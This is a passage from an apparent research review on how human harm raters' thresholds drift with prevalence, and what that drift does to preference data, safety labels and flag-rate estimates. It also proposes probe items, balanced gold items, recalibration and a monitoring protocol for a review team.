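Suppose the rater's impressions of the two answers are x₁ and x₂, and their threshold is t. They flag the first answer if x₁ is greater than t, so a change in t can change the flag. But they choose the first answer as less harmful if

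x₁ < x₂

Subtracting t from both sides gives x₁ − t < x₂ − t, which is the same condition. The threshold cancels, whatever its value.

Suppose a rater's impressions of two borderline answers average 0.8 and 1.2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the impressions has a standard deviation of √2, so the rater chooses the first answer with probability Φ(0.4/√2), or 61%. The table also shows how often the rater would flag both answers or neither.

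| Threshold | First answer chosen as less harmful | Both flagged as unsafe | Neither flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 1 | 61% | 24% | 24% |
| 2.47 | 61% | 0.5% | 86% |

When raters comparing two answers can mark them "both unsafe", the preference data depends on their threshold for harm. If a developer discards the pairs marked this way, a lower threshold removes more borderline pairs from the training set. If the developer uses those pairs to teach the model to refuse, a lower threshold teaches it to refuse more often. With a very high threshold, raters would rarely use the option, and the model would learn which of two harmful answers is better without learning to avoid both.

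People may also be more consistent when they compare two items. *Comparative Separation* (2026) credits this finding to Louis Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, which psychologists use to build scales from choices between pairs. This advantage is separate from cancelling the threshold, because a rater's choices could be noisy without depending on the threshold, as the 61% in the example shows.

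When a rater compares two answers, the threshold cancels out only if it applies equally to both. Suppose one answer contains an insult and the other contains advice on evading the police. If insults have become rare in the queue and now seem worse, but the rater's view of the advice hasn't changed, the rater may choose differently. A comparison between two insults would be less vulnerable to this problem. According to range-frequency theory, the surrounding items can also make the difference between two answers seem larger or smaller without reversing their order, so a rating of how much better one answer is may change even when the choice stays the same.

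Preferences built from separate scores are also exposed to shifts in a rater's standard. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a numerical scale. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. If a developer created a preference pair by subtracting a March score from a June score, any change in the rater's standard between those months would become part of the apparent preference.

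### One project with both kinds of judgment

Some developers collect both choices and flags for the same model. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) did this to train Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. In one task, people chose the best of several replies. In another, they tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, such as a ban on threats, and then said whether it had. The researchers trained separate reward models on the choices and the rule judgments, used both to improve Sparrow, and then collected more data from the improved version.

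As the chatbot gets safer, people in the second task see fewer violations, so their threshold could shift from one round to the next. A lower threshold would teach the rule model to penalise borderline replies, making Sparrow too cautious, while a higher one would lead the rule model to let more violations through. The choices between replies would not directly correct either error, because people making them don't judge what counts as breaking the rule. By the end, Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so. This figure is also based on participants' yes-or-no answers, so a shift in their threshold would affect it too.

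The person who attacked the chatbot also judged the result. People more skilled at provoking violations would see more of them, so two people working on the same version of Sparrow could see violations at different rates. Attackers might also want to believe that they had succeeded. The experiments on dots and medical images had no equivalent, because participants did not produce the items they judged.

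According to Glaese and colleagues, the developers of the chatbots LaMDA and BlenderBot 3 collected absolute judgments and no preferences between replies. Anthropic had people choose the better of two replies when they wanted help and the worse one when they were attacking the model. Anthropic's method produces red-team data without requiring anyone to set a threshold, but it doesn't measure how often the model is unsafe, because people must pick a worse reply even when both are harmless.

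### PluriHarms and its reanalysis

The best recent data on how people disagree about harm comes from *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. The scale's examples were a question about the weather in Seattle at the bottom and one about trafficking children at the top. Raters were to use their own values for everything in between.

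To get borderline cases, Li and colleagues had a language model write prompts at eleven levels of harm, then selected the 150 so that about 64% would come from the middle three levels and only 2% from the two extremes. People disagreed most about prompts at the middle and moderately high levels. Those who reported more experience of toxicity online tended to give higher ratings. One might expect them to give lower ratings if exposure to severe content makes milder content seem acceptable, but people who are sensitive to toxicity may notice and remember more of it.

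Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed these ratings to see whether inconsistent raters affected the results. For each rater, they compared how much ratings varied within a type of harm, such as crime, with how much they varied within random groups of that rater's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average than the other half. They then repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took each panel's majority verdict, counting a rating above 50 as harmful.

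The paper's headline result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix suggests a smaller effect. Panels drawn only from consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, and panels drawn only from inconsistent raters reversed it on 11 prompts. The total is about 18.6% only if the two counts are added. Even the 11% figure would probably be lower in an ordinary queue, because so many of these prompts were chosen to be borderline.

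It is also somewhat unclear what the measure captures. Someone who rates every crime prompt at 90 counts as more consistent than someone who gives petty theft and murder different scores. Since Li and colleagues deliberately varied the severity of the prompts, some of the "inconsistent" raters may have been more discerning. Removing them could make the labels more uniform without making them more accurate.

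Neither paper shows an effect of prevalence, because everyone rated the same 150 prompts. The 13-point difference is between people, but it could be mistaken for a shift in one group's threshold. If a company replaced half of its raters in the same month it installed a filter, its harm ratings could rise or fall because the raters had changed, even if each person's threshold stayed the same.

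## Designs that could hold the threshold still

To hold its raters' threshold still, a team needs to be able to tell when the threshold has moved. Many labelling projects hide test items among the ordinary work, but these are usually easy because they are meant to catch people who aren't paying attention. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records of people who each labelled 200 images with 10 attention checks mixed in. One person passed eight of the checks even though their accuracy declined in the second half of the session. The researchers picked this person as an example of drift, so the case doesn't show how common drift is, but it does show that someone can pass most easy checks while their judgment of other items changes.

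### Measuring drift with probe items

Probe items work better because they are borderline posts, which raters flag about half the time. The main difficulty is sample size. Suppose raters flag 50% of the probes in March and 60% in June, with 200 separate judgments each time. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 · 0.5/200 + 0.6 · 0.4/200) = 0.0495

or about 5 percentage points. The rise is only about two standard errors, so a team that set its alarm at that level would miss a real change of this size about half the time. To catch it 80% of the time, the team would need about 385 judgments in each period. Changes this small matter. A rise from 50% to 60% corresponds to a drop of 0.25 in the threshold, which would take a rater with a d′ of 2 from flagging 19% of a queue with 5% prevalence to flagging 26%.

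The annotation study in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* shows how a careful check can still miss a shift. Two annotators labeled two batches of uses of the phrase "rather than". In each batch, each annotator saw 40 early examples again later under new identifiers, for 80 repeats each. One annotator gave 61 of the 80 the same label both times. Of the other 19, the annotator moved three into "annoying" and four out of it. The second annotator gave 67 the same label.

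The annotator with 67 matching labels is the one whose rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches. The repeats could not have revealed that rise, because each appeared in the same batch as its original. Repeating first-batch examples in the second batch would have been better, but 80 would still have been too few. A rise of 4.4 percentage points changes only three or four labels in 80, and chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small.

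Averages can also hide drift when raters move in opposite directions. In a later session with different examples, one annotator's rate for 2026 papers rose from 11.5% to 17.9%, while the other's fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. Some of this may be chance, but a team should still compare each rater with their own earlier answers as well as tracking the group.

A change in the probe rate could also come from fatigue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured how many times in a row annotators gave the same label, since long runs may mean that an annotator has stopped thinking about each item. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches. Long runs became more common in the batches where agreement fell fastest.

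As harm became rarer, raters would produce longer runs of identical labels even without fatigue. If a rater flags a share q of a randomly ordered queue, the average run is about 1/(2q(1 − q)) labels, which is 2 when q is 50% and 3.2 when q is 19%. Run length therefore indicates fatigue only if it exceeds what the flag rate predicts.

Fifteen probes a day would take up only 5% of the time of a rater who judges 300 posts a day, though someone also has to find suitable posts and replace those that raters start to recognise. Researchers have had people label hate speech twice to measure their consistency, but nobody seems to have published a harm-rating project that used borderline probes to track a threshold.

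### Balanced gold items

Asking raters to keep their threshold fixed would be the easiest way to prevent drift, but warnings and instructions failed in the dot studies. Weatherford and colleagues note that the shift has also persisted in face matching, despite extra time to decide and warnings about errors. Changing the gold items has better support.

Raters learn from gold items with feedback how common harm is, as well as where the boundary lies. A team can therefore make half of its gold items harmful even if harm is rare in the queue. Epping and colleagues tested this in Study 2, a field experiment on DiagnosUs, the app that Wolfe used for skin lesions. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts. Two thirds of the images came without feedback, and in every condition 20% of these showed blasts. The other third were gold items, and participants saw the right answer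 after each one.

Epping and colleagues varied the share of blasts among the gold items (20% or 50%) and the response format (a yes-or-no answer or a slider for the probability that the cell was a blast). They randomly assigned the app's users to the four combinations, which ended up with 67 to 75 participants each. Users chose whether to enter, and the analysis included only those who completed at least 200 trials. The best performers on the gold items won prizes of up to $30.

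Making 50% of the gold items blasts, instead of 20%, reduced misses and increased false alarms on the images without feedback, whether people gave yes-or-no answers or probabilities. With 20%, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts and wrongly flagged about 10–15% of the normal cells. With 50%, the two error rates were much closer.

Feedback may not be the whole explanation. The balanced gold items also raised the overall share of blasts from 20% to 30% and changed the best strategy for winning a prize. People who answered yes or no were ranked by accuracy, so the best threshold was high when only 20% of gold items were blasts and lower when half were. Harm raters whose pay or job depends on their accuracy on gold items face the same incentive.

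Labelling text may work similarly. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, had crowd workers judge whether products matched a search. About 83% of the results were "not matching", and the share of gold items with that answer ranged from 8% to 84% across five groups. Individual workers were most accurate when the gold items resembled the queue (79%, compared with 75% for the most even mix), but majority votes were most accurate with the most even mix (87.7%, compared with 85%). The difference in majority votes could be chance, especially since only 25 workers passed the training in one group and 17 in the other.

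In a harm queue, the extra false alarms could be a serious problem. If 50 of 1,000 posts are harmful, each percentage point added to the false alarm rate produces 9.5 more wrong flags, while each point taken off the miss rate catches 0.5 more harmful posts. Balanced gold items therefore make most sense where misses would do great harm or a second reviewer checks every flag. Epping and colleagues warn that the effects may differ in content moderation, and nobody seems to have tested how gold-item prevalence affects harm ratings.

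### Recalibrating probabilities

When raters give probabilities, a team can also correct their answers afterwards. Epping and colleagues did this with the formula

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

where p is the probability someone gave and f is the corrected one. The left side and the logarithm on the right are log-odds, which are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Raising β moves every answer toward "blast", and raising α above 1 moves answers further from 50%. If α is 1 and β is 0, nothing changes. A program chooses the values that best fit the known answers to the gold items, then applies them to the other images.

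The researchers first fitted α and β separately for each person. They then averaged the corrected answers of nine people for each image and applied the formula again to the averages, with new values of α and β. The table shows approximate error rates when 20% of the gold items were blasts and anything above 50% counted as "blast".

| Labels | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
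| One person, corrected individually | 60% | 3% |
| Nine people, yes-or-no majority | 28% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually and averaged | 55% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, with the average also corrected | 9% | 3% |

Correcting individuals made misses much more common. Epping and colleagues suggest that this can be unstable when each person has judged few gold items, and can overcorrect when prevalence is low. But misses could rise even if the correction worked perfectly. Someone who misses 37.5% of blasts and wrongly flags 12.5% of normal cells has a d′ of about 1.5. At 20% prevalence, such a person seldom has enough evidence to be more than 50% sure that a cell is a blast. If their probabilities were accurate and they flagged only cells that were more than 50% likely to be blasts, they would maximise accuracy but miss 58% of blasts and wrongly flag 5% of normal cells, which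 is close to the observed rates.

Averaging doesn't solve this, because it keeps each person's caution even when their combined evidence is strong. Suppose two people with independent impressions each put the chance of a blast at 36%, up from a starting point of 20%. Their combined evidence justifies about 56%, but their average is still 36%. In an example from the experiment, about 75% of the images with average probabilities between 29% and 43% showed blasts.

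Correcting the average removes this excess caution. With illustrative values of α = 3 and β = 2.8, which are not from the paper, an average of 36% becomes 75% and an average of 10% becomes 2%. An average of only 28% is then enough to count as a blast. Adding people to the panel reduced misses with this correction, but without it misses stayed at around 55% regardless of panel size.

Epping and colleagues then trained image classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the true answers on images they had not seen. The classifiers' errors largely followed those in the labels. When 20% of the gold items were blasts, the classifier trained on the corrected averages missed the fewest blasts. The one trained on yes-or-no majorities missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in its training labels. However, every classifier's probabilities were less accurate than those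 in its training labels.

To use this method for harm, a team would need several raters' estimates of how likely each post is to break the policy, and gold items that resemble the queue. If half the gold items were harmful but only 5% of the queue was, the fitted β would be too high by ln(19), or about 2.9, and the team would have to subtract that amount. The fit can also go out of date if raters start to use the slider differently. No harm-rating project seems to have tried correcting the average this way.

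### Short blocks with feedback

Raters can also get gold items in a short block. In Wolfe's search experiments, similar blocks of common targets with feedback improved detection. Caruso and colleagues note that this improvement persisted when targets became rare again and feedback stopped.

Becker and colleagues compared putting extra feedback trials in a single block with scattering them through a search task. In the task, 102 students looked for a letter T in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Each student did the task both with and without the 50 extra trials. For about half of the students, the extra trials formed one block in the middle, and half of them contained a T. For the rest, the extra trials were scattered among the others and always contained a T. Both arrangements helped students find more of the rare targets, with no clear difference between them, and false alarms stayed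 below 2.2%.

When people searched for either a T or an O, they improved more on the letter that appeared more often in the extra trials. A harm team would therefore need practice posts for every important kind of harm, since practice with threats might not help raters spot instructions for making a weapon. Airports already do something similar with software that adds fictitious guns and explosives to the X-ray images of real bags, notifies screeners at once when they find one, and records their performance.

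These results apply most directly to long transcripts, because the extra trials changed where people looked but not their decision threshold. For short posts, Wolfe's lesion experiment is a closer comparison, since people judged one image at a time. A block with feedback and 50% melanomas lowered the threshold in the next block of 80 images, and the effect was as strong in the last 40 images as in the first 40. However, Weatherford and colleagues report that in face matching, bursts of trials with many mismatches did not stop the shift.

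A block could also push the threshold too far, or raise it if too few items are harmful. Wolfe points out that some prevalence should leave the threshold unchanged, but nobody has found that prevalence, and it may differ between tasks. The blocks also take time and expose raters to more harmful material. Nobody seems to have tested them on harm ratings.

### Changing what raters compare

If raters judge posts by comparing them with one another, a team could give them a fixed set of examples as anchors. These should cover the whole severity range, so that the worst post raters have in mind stays the same when a filter removes blatant posts. The best evidence for this is Levari's finding that extending the range reduced or eliminated the shift.

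Range-frequency theory predicts a smaller benefit if range and rank count equally. In the earlier example of a queue where 6% of posts are harmful and a filter removes everything above 75, the threshold falls from 50 to 31. Adding 20 anchors for every 100 posts, spread evenly from 0 to 100, would raise it only to about 37. The anchors restore the range but barely change the rank of a borderline post, because most of the posts are still mild. Restoring the rank completely would require about as many harmful posts as harmless ones.

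Anchors can also steer raters in unintended ways. The instructions in the "rather than" study gave one example of an annoying use, which rejected an alternative that nobody would choose. The researchers, who later studied such alternatives as a possible cause of annoyance, acknowledge that the example may have drawn annotators' attention to them. A harm team should therefore use several anchors at each level, covering different kinds of harm.

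Researchers use anchors in harm ratings, but apparently nobody has tested whether these anchors prevent drift. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) defined each point on a five-point scale, from "no harm or negative impact" to severe and possibly irreversible harm. Such definitions help raters understand the scale, but raters still have to decide what counts as "minor" or "significant". In the translation scores that Mathur and colleagues analysed, sequence effects remained even though marks divided the scale into quarters.

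Giving each rater a separate random order takes almost no effort. Mathur and colleagues recommend it because the effects of neighbouring items then largely average out across raters. Randomising the order can't prevent a shift caused by the overall mix, which is the same for everyone. It also conflicts with software that ranks posts by severity, which may show a rater the worst posts first and milder ones later. A team could keep a separate queue for emergencies and randomise the rest.

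Mixing sources in one queue protects comparisons between them, as in the earlier example of two models. The "rather than" study included some 2019 papers in a batch drawn mainly from 2026, citing Levari and colleagues as the reason. A team scoring safety can mix replies from an old model and a new one without showing raters which is which.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* compares harm ratings of eight model releases collected in two phases, with 17 annotators in the first phase and 12 in the second. The annotators did not know which model had produced a reply, but the two panels could still have used the scale differently. Having the second panel also rate a few hundred first-phase replies, mixed in with the new ones, would test for this, though the team would have to pay for some ratings twice.

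Pairwise comparison removes the threshold, as long as the threshold applies equally to both items. Becker and colleagues describe the nearest evidence, an experiment by Taylor and others in which people picked the item that looked most like the target instead of saying whether a target was there. The low-prevalence effect disappeared in that experiment. But when Gillies and Kosovicheva then asked people whether the item they had picked was a target, the effect returned. A harm team would face the same difficulty, because choosing the worst of five posts doesn't establish that it breaks the policy.

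Raters could compare each post with a fixed borderline post of the same kind and flag the ones that seem worse. If a run of mild posts makes everything look more harmful, it should affect both posts, so the comparison should stay about the same. Raters would have to read more, and whoever chose the reference posts would in effect be setting the policy. AI developers often collect pairwise judgments of harm, but nobody seems to have tested whether fixed reference posts keep a harm threshold stable.

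### Correcting the flag rate

A team can also let the threshold move and correct for it. If H is the raters' hit rate and F is their false alarm rate, solving the flag-rate formula for the prevalence p gives

p = (flag rate − F)/(H − F)

For a rater with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 1, H is 84.1% and F is 15.9%. A flag rate of 19.3% therefore gives a prevalence of (19.3 − 15.9)/(84.1 − 15.9), or 5%.

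The correction fails if H and F are out of date. If the threshold drops to 0.7, the flag rate in the same queue rises to about 28%. With the old values of H and F, the formula gives a prevalence of 17% instead of the true 5%. With the new values (H = 90.3%, F = 24.2%), it gives the correct 5%. If the threshold instead rises to 2.47, the old values give −20%, which is obviously wrong. A lowered threshold is more dangerous because the error looks plausible.

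Keeping H and F up to date means regularly testing raters on gold items without giving them feedback. F matters most when harm is rare. At 5% prevalence, an error of one percentage point in F changes the estimated prevalence by about 1.4 points. Estimating F with a standard error of one point takes more than 1,300 judgments of harmless items. Researchers use such corrections for automated judges, but there seems to be no published example of a team continually updating them for human harm raters.

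Epping and colleagues recommend using separate items to measure raters and to give them feedback. They suggest giving the measurement set the same prevalence of harmful items as the queue. But at 5% prevalence, only 50 of every 1,000 judgments would be of harmful items, so an estimate of H from 1,000 judgments would have a standard error of about five percentage points. Including more harmful items would make the estimate more precise but slightly change the prevalence that raters experience.

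### A protocol for one review team

The plan below is for a hypothetical team of 12 raters who each make 300 judgments a day, five days a week, in a queue where about 5% of posts are harmful. It has not been tested as a whole. The table shows how each rater would spend the day.

| Items | Number per day | Feedback | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice posts, half of them harmful at first | 20 | After every answer | Keep the threshold in place |
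| Ordinary posts | 250 | None | The team's normal work |
| Probe items | 15 | None | Show whether the threshold has moved |
| Gold items, one fifth of them harmful | 15 | None | Estimate H and F |

Before the work starts, a panel of policy experts labels the practice posts and 300 gold items, with each expert working in a different random order. The team also runs a pilot to choose the probes, 300 posts that raters flag between 30% and 70% of the time. With 300 gold items and 300 probes, a rater sees the same item only once every 20 working days. Raters start each morning with the practice block. The team mixes the rest of the day's items from all sources and gives each rater a separate random order.

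Managers should not tell raters what share of the queue is harmful. Lyu and colleagues point out that even without feedback, people can show the low-prevalence effect when they know how common targets are. For the same reason, managers should judge raters on their hit rate and false alarm rate separately rather than on overall accuracy.

The first four weeks set the baseline. After that, the team gets 900 probe judgments a week, enough to measure a change from the baseline with a standard error of about two percentage points. If the probe rate differs from the baseline by more than four points two weeks in a row, the team should assume the threshold has moved. For a single rater, a week's 75 probes can reveal only changes of about 13 points or more. The team should compare each rater's results with that rater's own baseline, so that a change of staff doesn't look like drift.

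When the alarm goes off, the team takes 2,000 ordinary posts from the baseline weeks and 2,000 recent ones, removes the old labels, and has its raters judge all 4,000 posts, mixed together in random orders. This takes a little over a day. Because the raters apply the same threshold to both sets, a difference in flag rates suggests the content has changed. If prevalence had fallen from 10% to 5%, this check would detect the drop about three times in four.

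The team can then increase the share of harmful posts in the practice block if raters have started to flag too few probes, or reduce it if they flag too many. The team can use the probes over the next few weeks to check whether this works. At first, the block adds 10 harmful posts to the 12 or 13 that a rater would otherwise see among the day's ordinary posts, so the team should shrink or drop it if it doesn't help.

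To produce its published figures, the team corrects the flag rate using current values of H and F. A week's gold items provide 180 judgments of harmful posts and 720 of harmless ones. With that many judgments, an estimated prevalence of 5% has a standard error of about two percentage points. Combining four weeks reduces the error to about one point, so the team should publish monthly figures unless the threshold moved during the month.

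A language model could provide another check. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* proposes having a model rate the same posts as people and sending disagreements to more human raters, whose majority vote decides. But if those raters share the shifted threshold, they may confirm the error. A more useful check would keep the model and its instructions unchanged and track whether the direction of disagreements changes. If raters increasingly flag posts that the model passes, either their threshold or the content has changed, and the probes can help show which.

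The model can't replace the human labels, because the team needs them to find out how often the model is wrong. If the team tests models against labels from a month when the raters' threshold was low, it may choose one that flags too much, and that model will keep flagging too much after the raters' threshold has recovered. The team should therefore check the model against the expert panel's labels. Each time the panel labels new items, it should also relabel some of its older ones without seeing its earlier answers.
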